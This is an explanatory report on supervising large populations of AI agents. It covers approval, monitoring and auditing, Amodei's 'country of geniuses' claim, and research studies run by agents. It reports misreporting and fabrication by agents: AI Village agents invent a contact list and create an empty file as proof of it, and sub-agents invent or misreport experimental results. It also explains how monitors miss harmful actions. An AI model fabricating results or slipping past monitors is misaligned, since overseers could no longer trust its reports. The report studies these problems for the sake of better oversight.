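# Oversight of large populations of highly capable autonomous AI agents

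## What a large population of AI agents is, and what supervising it means

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or laboratory software. An agent population is all the agents that one organisation runs at the same time, or that work on one task. Oversight of a population is people's ability to see what the agents do, judge it, and correct or stop it, either directly or through other software. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had about 30,000 agents at work on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects far more agents, amounting to a "country of geniuses" inside a data centre.

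### Agents, instances and sub-agents

Most current agents rely on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to respond to written instructions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes the rest of the machinery as a loop. The model plans how to make progress, acts through a tool, observes the outcome, and starts again. Software around the model turns its text into actions and feeds the results back to it. ("Plans" here means producing output that would count as planning if a person produced it, and doesn't imply understanding or intent.) Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent more loosely, as any AI system with tools for taking actions. Under either definition, an agent can change files, databases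 and messages, so a person can't see everything it did by reading its final answer.

Suppose a biology laboratory wants to know whether a drug slows cell growth. A researcher gives an agent a folder of measurements and asks for an analysis. The agent finds some odd readings, writes a short program to clean the data, runs a statistical test, fixes the program after an error, and drafts a page of results with a graph. Nobody told it which readings to leave out, and that choice may determine whether the drug appears to work. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, traces the difficulty to this freedom. A user who gives an agent a goal also lets it decide how to pursue that goal, and if its actions diverge from the goal, it can alter data or delete files.

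A computer can run many copies of the same trained model. Each running copy, called an instance, has its own context, which is the instructions, documents and earlier steps it works from. The laboratory could start 200 instances of its analysis agent, one for each experiment, and each would have access only to its own folder. Extra instances need computing power but no further training, so a population of agents can grow much faster than the staff who supervise it.

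Some agents can also start other agents. A researcher might ask one agent to analyse all 200 experiments, and that agent might divide the work among twenty sub-agents and assemble their results. The researcher would then have twenty-one agents to supervise, having chosen only one. In consultations with Australian industry in 2026, Reid and colleagues found that commercial coding agents already delegate in this way, while organisations rarely built systems of connected agents on purpose. A sub-agent should receive only those of its parent's permissions that its task requires. Sub-agents may also keep running unnoticed after somebody stops the parent, so the framework recommends a shutdown signal that reaches every sub-agent, a time limit on each one, and a limit on how many there can be.

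### Forms of supervision

The most cautious arrangement is to require approval before the agent acts. The laboratory's agent can propose deleting a file, but it cannot do so until the researcher agrees. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for approval of each action by default. Supervision can begin even earlier, with limits that make many approvals unnecessary. If the agent can read the raw measurements but cannot alter them, nobody has to review changes to them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced software developers, who did this kind of preparatory work and also planned tasks jointly with the agent. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all used agents heavily, so the interviews provide little evidence about less practised users.

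A person can also watch an agent while it works. If the researcher follows the agent's log and notices that it is about to drop every reading from one plate of cells, she can steer it, which means changing its course without ending the task. For example, she might tell it to keep those readings and mark them as doubtful.

As people gain experience with agents, they seem to move from approving each step to watching and steering. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions of experience. Over a similar span, interruptions rose from 5% to around 9% of turns, where a turn is the work an agent does between starting and next stopping. Anthropic interprets this as evidence of active monitoring. That interpretation is reasonable, but the figures come from one company's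 own product, and an interruption count doesn't measure whether people stepped in at the right moments. Part of the shift may also be practical, since approving each step becomes harder as the number of steps grows.

Auditing happens after the agent has acted. The researcher can compare the agent's graph with the raw measurements, read the cleaning program, and ask a colleague to repeat the analysis, all without delaying the agent. Audits work well for a draft but poorly for an email to a hospital, because the email has already been sent. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface appeared irreversible, but when agents take a very large number of actions, even a small share can include serious ones.

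Stopping the agent is the last resort. A person ends the run, withdraws the agent's access, and restores the earlier state if a copy exists. If the agent overwrote the only copy of the measurements, stopping it prevents further damage but doesn't recover them.

### What supervision requires of a person

Whichever form the laboratory chooses, the researcher needs evidence, time, competence and authority.

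Supervisors can easily overestimate the evidence they have. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people oversaw agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and some misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, even though their success at finding defects varied a good deal. The laboratory's researcher could make the same mistake by rerunning the agent's program. She would get the same graph each time and learn nothing about the readings the agent discarded before making it. She needs the list of discarded readings and the reason for each. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, similarly concludes that a human check catches errors only when the person looks at the right layer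 of the work, trusts the agent about as much as it deserves, and has a recorded standard to meet.

Supervisors have little time because they usually have another job to do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that a user must pursue her own goal with the agent while granting permissions, checking its accuracy, judging the safety of its steps, and foreseeing their consequences. Reid and colleagues propose that organisations set a maximum review load for each reviewer and slow or pause agents when the queue exceeds it. This advice may be hard to follow because it means giving up some of the output the organisation bought the agents to produce.

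In the example, competence means knowing enough biology and statistics to recognise a bad exclusion. Even the experienced developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed found agents' code difficult to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Software is also comparatively easy to check, because a program can often check another program's output, while few such automatic checks exist for the interpretation of an experiment. People who only review may also lose the skills that reviewing requires, so Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations reserve a proportion of decisions for humans.

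Authority is the simplest of the four, but an organisation can overlook it. A technician who sees the agent discarding good data must be able to halt it immediately, without first finding the head of the laboratory. Otherwise she can approve the agent's actions but cannot effectively intervene. A legal duty of oversight does not settle these matters by itself. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that the oversight provisions of the European Union's AI Act fit poorly with systems designed to operate largely without people.

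### How a population differs from a single agent

Volume is the most obvious difference. A researcher can study one analysis carefully in an afternoon, but not 200. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026), which presents a tool for surveying collections of AI-generated papers, warns that autonomous research systems can produce large volumes of work with methodological errors, unsupported claims or misleading evaluations. Reviewers under this load tend to over-trust the automated output. They also tend to develop approval fatigue, in which they scrutinize less after many requests and eventually approve by reflex. Reid and colleagues call this condition oversight saturation and warn that it can persist for a long time before a failure reveals it.

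Speed causes a separate problem that extra reviewers do not solve. If one agent enters a wrong unit conversion in a shared table, other agents might use it in dozens of analyses within minutes, and one of them might order supplies based on the result. A larger staff could review more of those analyses by evening, but the order would already have gone out. The laboratory therefore has to make the agents wait at certain points or set automatic limits on what they can do before someone reviews their work.

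Agents can also fail as a group even if each passes every test alone, because each treats what the others produce as fact. Reid and colleagues describe an example from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies shared files and a group chat. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to look the list up, created an empty file and named it as if it were the list. Every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. The four spent four days searching, although people repeatedly told them there was no list, and each lost more than eight hours of working time before a human stopped them. Later models may invent less, but the way the error spread is a more lasting concern. It could spread without any messages between the agents, so someone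 reading only their conversation could have missed the moment when they began to treat the invention as fact.

The last difference is that the agents are copies, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Two hundred human analysts make different mistakes, and one often catches what another has missed. If the laboratory's agent wrongly treats high readings as instrument faults, all 200 instances will probably do so, and the drug will look equally effective in every experiment. Their agreement is then only weak evidence that the drug works. Using different models helps less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues, whose work the Australian framework cites, evaluated more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Identical copies do have one advantage, since the laboratory can correct a flaw in every instance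 at once. But it has to find the flaw first, and the usual warning sign, disagreement between colleagues, may never appear.

### Monitors, flags and escalation

People cannot review everything a large population of agents does, so organisations use monitors, which are programs that check agents' actions or records for problems. A monitor is often itself an AI model. It may check an action before the agent carries it out, when it can still block the action, or go through the records later. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic does both. When a monitor finds something suspicious, it flags the action or record for further checking. Passing a flagged case to a human reviewer is called escalation.

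In the laboratory, a monitor might flag any analysis that discards an unusual number of readings. It may miss an analysis in which the agent threw away good data, or flag one in which the agent rightly removed readings from a broken instrument. The detection rate is the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags. The two tend to rise together, because a stricter rule catches more bad analyses but also sends more good ones to the researcher, whose attention is already scarce. When nearly everything the agents do is harmless, even a low false alarm rate can mean many false alarms.

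The false alarm rate is easier to estimate than the detection rate, because reviewers can check what the monitor flagged and a sample of ordinary work. Estimating the detection rate requires knowing about the harmful actions that the monitor missed. Reid and colleagues recommend testing human reviewers by planting errors and counting how many they catch, a method that also works for software. The laboratory could, for example, plant ten analyses with known faults. The result applies to the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant and is much weaker evidence about other kinds. A monitor that runs on the same model as the agents may also share their blind spots.

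### Capability and supervision as separate questions

Claims about large agent populations usually combine the question of whether the agents are as capable as their developers claim with the question of whether people can supervise them. Evidence on one does not settle the other. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish what AI systems can do from the combined capacity of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt them, and treat the two as quantities that can change at different rates. They acknowledge that neither has an agreed unit of measurement, so the comparison helps organise the problem but does not produce a score. They also note that quite limited systems can be hard to control once enough of them are running or once they feed into important decisions.

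Doubts about agents' capability are therefore only partly reassuring. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the research organisation tested six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its capabilities index. This counts against the strongest claims about what agents can do, but it does not make a population of them easy to supervise. Agents that fall short of a competent employee still act quickly and in large numbers, and they leave more errors to find. Better agents should make fewer errors, but the laboratory may then have no staff who can recognise the ones that remain.

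## Amodei's claim of a "country of geniuses" and the abilities it assumes

Dario Amodei describes a "country of geniuses" in two long essays, one from October 2024 on the good that AI might do and one from January 2026 on the dangers. Both essays define the AI he has in mind by the same six properties, so readers can check the claim one property at a time.

### The two essays

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei describes "powerful AI", a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can and work alone for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary. It has no body but can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The computers used to train it can run millions of instances, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. These instances can pursue separate tasks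 or collaborate as people do.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei repeats the definition almost word for word but changes much of what surrounds it. In 2024 he thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. In January 2026 he wrote that it could be as little as one to two years away, about a year later than his earliest date in 2024, and that it could also be considerably further off. His view of AI that builds better AI changed more. In 2024 he assumed, in a footnote, that this would matter less than people might imagine because other limits would slow it. In 2026 he wrote that the process had already started at Anthropic, and that within one to two years one generation of AI might build the next without human help.

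The figure of 50 million appears only in the second essay. Amodei asks the reader to picture a country that appears around 2027 with, "say, 50 million people", all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. He gives no calculation for the number, and the wording suggests he chose a round figure for the analogy. He is also imprecise about speed. His definition gives a range of 10 to 100 times human speed, but in the thought experiment he writes "hundreds of times" and then, in the same sentence, ten actions for each human one.

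He then asks what a national security adviser should fear from such a country, and lists five dangers. The country might have hostile aims. If it is obedient, terrorists could use it to cause destruction, and a dictator or company could use it to seize power. Even a peaceful country could cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth, and the speed of change could destabilise societies in ways nobody foresees. Fortune (2026) opened its coverage with his suggestion that this might be the most serious national security threat in a century.

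The danger of hostile aims is the most directly relevant to oversight. Amodei expects training to produce many strange behaviours, some of them persistent and destructive. He rejects both the view that training makes AI systems safely obedient and the view that they will inevitably seek power. He warns that the strange behaviours may not appear in testing or small-scale use. If he is right, good behaviour by a few hundred agents is weak evidence that a million will behave well. In the same essay he called substantially slowing the technology untenable, but later that year he called for a voluntary global slowdown, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* recounts.

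### Expert skill across fields

The best evidence for expert skill comes from mathematics. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. It also reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out, but that score depends heavily on the software around the model. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, measured 99.9% with memory-management features that OpenAI designed and 62.7% with the standard software it uses to compare models from different companies.

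As an example, Amodei cites his own company's model, Claude Opus 4.5, which did better than any human candidate ever had on an engineering interview that Anthropic often gives. Interviews are useful for hiring people because those who do well usually have other skills that the interview doesn't test. Employers have no comparable experience with models, so they may learn much less from a model's record score about how it would do the rest of the job. Amodei partly concedes this in another footnote, where he distinguishes writing all the code from doing a software engineer's whole job.

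Models do worse where the work requires judgement. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) adds that models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. The likely cause is reinforcement learning, the training method behind much of the recent progress, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This works well when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but badly when success is hard to define or slow to appear, as in choosing a new research direction. Choosing research directions well is a large part of what distinguishes a Nobel Prize winner, and better scores in mathematics provide little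 evidence that models can do it.

### Work lasting days or weeks

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how much work an agent can do alone. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR has people do a large set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified notation, the probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

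p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *k* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time. Suppose *h* is 12 hours and *k* is 1. The model then completes 80% of three-hour tasks but only 20% of 48-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. A horizon of 12 hours does not mean that the agent worked for 12 hours. It measures how long the task takes a person, and the agent may finish much sooner.

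The original 2025 task set combined three collections. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the tasks ranged from 66 small steps of 1 to 30 seconds to problems on which most human experts can make progress in eight hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that results rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

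The last of these estimates has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. To find the point where a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set and failed too few to establish an upper limit. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that set. METR has since added open-ended tasks and much longer ones in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, some abilities continue to grow exponentially on the new set, but METR estimated how long the added tasks would take people. Timing people on them would be expensive, because one attempt at a month-long task takes a month of an expert's work.

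Equal multiples of time also don't represent equal gains in ability. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, and that difficulty rises almost steadily outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. So a straight line on METR's chart can hide changes in the rate of real improvement.

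The tasks are tidier than most work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists differences that METR acknowledged in the original study: a computer could score every task, none involved other autonomous agents, few required careful use of a limited resource, and few penalized mistakes. He adds that the people whose times served as the human baseline were a small and biased sample, and concludes that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That conclusion goes too far, because the same tasks do separate weak models from much more useful ones, even if they don't show how either would handle a real project.

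Agents appear less capable in company records. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. Agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after he adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times higher, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR compares agents with generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. Correcting for the full tenfold difference would still leave the extrapolations three to four times too high. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied. This is weaker evidence because staff choose what to delegate. If they delegate harder work as models improve, the figure will rise slowly even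 as the agents get better.

METR has also tried measuring progress by an agent's "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes as the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. METR based its test on a public contest to train a language model as quickly as possible, in which human contributors spent roughly $2,500 of labour on each 1% gain in speed. Six models each had up to $10,000 to improve an entry that people had already refined heavily. The best two gained about 1% and 1.5%, and the estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Above those budgets, people were better value. The estimate of human cost is very uncertain and stronger models have since appeared, but the result matters for Amodei's claim because his agents would have to keep making progress after the easy improvements ran out.

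These horizons also differ from Amodei's definition in reliability. He describes an agent that completes weeks of work as a smart employee would. A model with a 50% horizon of two weeks would still fail half of all two-week assignments, and someone would have to check the work to find the failures.

### Computers and laboratory equipment

Agents have quickly become much better at operating ordinary software through the screen. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of this skill, at about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. The times come from simulations. An agent that misses more than a quarter of the marks does not yet meet Amodei's definition, which requires it to be better than the most capable humans.

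An agent running laboratory equipment can send a valid command to a robot arm without knowing that a tube has leaked or that somebody mislabelled a sample. OSWorld is a screen-based test and contains no such problems, so its scores provide almost no evidence about this part of Amodei's claim.

### How many copies could run

One can largely calculate whether a developer could run millions of instances. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token requires a certain number of calculations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One can use the speed of the training computers to estimate how many tokens they could produce, and so how many agents they could run.

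The assumptions in this example are illustrative. Suppose that a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days. This is about the size of the largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4. The run lasts 8.64 million seconds, so the computers perform about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second. Running a model usually uses chips less efficiently than training it, partly because they spend time waiting for data from memory. If it is a quarter as efficient, the computers perform about 1.45 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second. At 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, they produce about 72 million tokens a second, enough to run about 1.4 million agents at once if each uses 50 tokens a second.

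The result moves in proportion to each assumption:

| Change to the example | Agents at once |
|---|---|
| None | 1.4 million |
| Training takes 200 days on half the hardware | 720,000 |
| Running the model is a tenth as efficient as training, not a quarter | 580,000 |
| Each token costs 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP | 480,000 |
| Each agent uses 10 tokens a second | 7.2 million |
| The training run is ten times larger but no longer | 14 million |

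Reaching 50 million agents would take about 35 times as much computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate a 35-fold increase takes a little over two years. Amodei's number is therefore more plausible than his presentation makes it seem. The estimate assumes that each token needs no more computing than before, but larger training runs usually produce larger models, which need more computing per token. Efficiency improvements reduce the computing needed.

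Epoch AI approached the question differently in 2025, by estimating how many human-equivalent "digital workers" OpenAI's hardware could support. It put the company's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day, based on estimates of its chips and ChatGPT's traffic. It then converted tokens into days of human work in two ways. Human thought runs at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would imply 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a METR task that takes a person an hour, which implies 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch combined the two methods to reach an estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

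The two totals are in different units, 1.4 million running copies and 7 million human workdays. Epoch's central figures imply about 2.7 million tokens per workday. A copy that runs around the clock at 50 tokens a second produces 4.3 million tokens a day, so the 1.4 million copies would do the work of about 2.3 million people. Both totals apply only to tasks that the models can do at all, as Epoch stresses.

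Chips must also hold each agent's context in memory, which the example leaves out. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* includes an October 2026 estimate, based on this constraint, that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on leading models, or billions on efficient open models. These totals cover many companies' chips, and much of this hardware will be used for other work. Even so, the number of copies is the best supported of the six properties in Amodei's definition.

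### Speed and cooperation

Amodei based the range of 10 to 100 times human speed on reading and writing. In 2024 AI systems could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. The advantage is smaller for thinking, since a model generating 50 tokens a second produces about 2,250 words a minute, six times Epoch's figure for human thought.

Running agents faster also means the same hardware can support fewer of them. If every agent in the example ran at 100 times the speed of human thought, the computers could support about 87,000 agents instead of 1.4 million. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid AI progress, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. The forecast assumes large gains in efficiency and the use of specialised chips.

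Generating tokens quickly also does not guarantee finishing tasks quickly. If GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, then at 50 tokens a second it took between 33 minutes and five and a half hours, so the person would have finished some tasks first. Newer models may need fewer tokens and providers can serve them faster, but agents still have to wait for programs to run and pages to load.

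The evidence is weakest for cooperation. METR's original tasks contained no other agents, so a high time horizon does not measure teamwork. Cooperation can also fail badly, as it did when agents in the AI Village spent four days searching for a list that did not exist. According to a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, even millions of automated researchers might make limited progress if nobody can divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. Testing a million chemical compounds on a computer is easy to divide among agents, but extra agents may add little to a proof in which each step depends on the one before.

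### Objections and replies

**Experiments and institutions limit the speed of progress.** Amodei accepts part of this objection. Cells take time to grow, some questions lack data, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and clinical trials must meet legal requirements. He expects these constraints to limit AI a lot at first and less over time, as AI finds ways around them. In biology, he thinks that having many more talented researchers could raise the rate of major discoveries tenfold or more. One of his examples is CRISPR, which scientists had known about since the 1980s as part of bacterial immune systems. They took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

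The example suggests that better ideas could have saved time. But it is a success chosen in hindsight, and it doesn't show how many other neglected facts would have led nowhere after years of experiments. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), puts more weight than Amodei does on human imperfections and on legal and institutional constraints. Clinical trials are one such constraint. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, any drug that regulators approve by 2030 through the current trial process is already in development, so AI is unlikely to contribute to an approved product by then.

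This objection only partly eases concerns about supervision. Slow experiments give people time to check an agent's plan, but software and network access impose no such delay. The limits that slow the development of cures therefore do little to prevent cyberattacks.

**Skills are uneven.** Amodei replies in a footnote that models are advancing fairly uniformly in every dimension, so this may not matter in the end. METR's results on judgement count against this, at least for now. Judgement also lags because it is hard to train models on work that no computer can check, so there is no strong reason to expect this gap to close at the same rate as the others. He could still be right in the longer run if the weak skills also pass the human level, only later. Until then, a developer could have a very large population of agents that excel at mathematics and programming but need people to tell them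 what is worth doing.

**Copies share blind spots.** A simple statistical model shows how much this could matter. If *n* copies give estimates whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, then averaging them is worth only as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.1, a million copies are worth about ten independent experts, and with 0.5 they are worth about two. These correlations are illustrative, and the formula applies to copies that judge the same question. It does not apply when they do separate jobs, or when they search for a proof that a computer can verify, since one success is then enough. Amodei's definition allows for some variety, because developers could train groups of copies for particular tasks, but training from the same starting model may leave many errors in common. A country of 50 million copies could therefore do an enormous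 amount of work while providing far fewer independent opinions than a university department.

**AI is a normal technology.** The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because inventing a method, turning it into products and reorganising work around them are separate steps, and the last is slow. They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning what people permit it to do. Organisations can withhold power from a capable system, and Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor told MIT Technology Review he was not surprised to see models fall short on METR's open-ended tasks.

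Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits hospitals and banks better than AI developers. A company that builds agents can put thousands to work on its own research without waiting for customers or regulators, and Anthropic has done so. According to The Indian Express, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Slow adoption elsewhere would not have prevented this. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that human researchers still control the process at Anthropic, as they predict. But METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part there.

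## Research projects given to agents and judged by researchers

In the summer of 2026, two groups published tests in which agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 carried out research projects. Experts rejected both papers that the agents wrote in one test, but in the other, agents outscored 28 experienced researchers. Since both tests used the same model, the difference must come from the projects and how people judged them.

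### Questions from two unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a method they call shadow evaluation in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They give an agent the central question of a good paper that isn't public yet, then ask that paper's authors to review what the agent writes. The agent cannot find the answer online or have memorised it in training, and the reviewers have already spent months on the same question.

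Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about whether researchers can measure and adjust a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers learned during training. The other was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Its goal was an alarm that goes off when the model becomes less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the correct answers.

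Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, credit for renting computer chips, and full access to the web. It could start sub-agents, including one that refereed the finished paper, and could send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools. The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. People stepped in three times. They fixed a fault in OpenClaw, the software running the agents. They added the sixth day after the agents submitted drafts that their own referee rated a weak reject. They also asked for a rewrite because the papers were almost unreadable.

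None of this help was with the research itself. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, although nine of the twelve collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve.

The original authors still rejected both papers. The personality paper received a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1, on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the personality paper, objected that the agent had apparently hand-picked its traits. The agent had also trained models on text typical of a trait and measured the trait mainly by counting typical words, which is close to circular. In the TabPFN paper, the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work.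 Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, called this "proof by example" and found that the alarm the agent recommended instead closely resembled published ones.

The logs show that the agents' early ideas resembled the authors' own, but the agents dropped the ambitious ones after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The referee sub-agent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of review, and it raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, although they needed to start again. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

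Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked or hidden results to make a paper more convincing. They found five cases in which a sub-agent invented or misreported a result. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check its sub-agents' work, caught all five before the final draft.

To see whether the model or OpenClaw was to blame, the team gave the TabPFN question to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own Codex software with the same budgets. This agent mismanaged its money in a different way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing. It found a real dataset, whereas the earlier agents had relied almost entirely on artificial changes to their data, but its experiments were again weak and it made no new contribution. This is the team's own judgment, because the published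 reviews by the original authors cover only the two Opus papers.

The reviewers were not neutral, since they knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own preferred answers, and co-authored the study. The core team includes Kapoor and Narayanan, who argue that AI is a normal technology, and the team acknowledges that its known doubts about runaway AI progress could have influenced the study's design. This would be more worrying if the papers had been borderline. Nguyen's objection, for example, is a point of logic that anyone can check.

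### Ten failures with a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents much narrower projects. The study covered ten common failures of alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier work, propose a training method, and use it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the trained model and posted the result for all five agents to see and build on.

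The score came from three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

c = (s − b) / (1 − b)

where *b* is the untrained model's score and *s* is the score after training. A method that raises the score from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions, which means multiplying them together and, for three benchmarks, taking the cube root. A method that closes 50%, 50% and 8% of the gap scores 27%, although the ordinary average is 36%. If it fails to improve even one benchmark, it scores zero, so an agent can't win by excelling at a single test.

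The agents could not use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, read each method's code before training. The program disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. This check was fairly loose, since a method could lose around 11 points on a test and still pass. All ten reported methods lowered scores for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

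The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, agents running Claude Sonnet 5 took about 60 hours to close 65% of the gap for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% for the released version. Both figures cover only the ten failures in the study.

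For comparison, 28 researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and scored them the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

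Anthropic does not call this a direct comparison, because the researchers never saw a result. If an idea failed because of one badly chosen setting, the researcher had no chance to change it, whereas the agents could test, repair and resubmit. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which biases it upwards. The test therefore shows that running many trials beats submitting an untested proposal, not that agents have better ideas. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both worked mainly by training the model to give its own honest answer even under pressure.

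Anthropic's chart for deception shows 85% for agents and 20% for people, which makes the difference look larger than it was. The 20% is the average for proposals from six researchers, while the 85% is the average of the final results of several runs, each of which involved many attempts. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human one. Depending on whether that means per cent or percentage points, the best human idea closed between 62% and 71% of the gap.

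### What separates the tests

| | Kirgis and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback during the work | AI reviewers' ratings of whole drafts, with written comments | Share of the gap closed, after every attempt |
| Final judge | An author of the original paper | A program, which used AI judges on some benchmarks |
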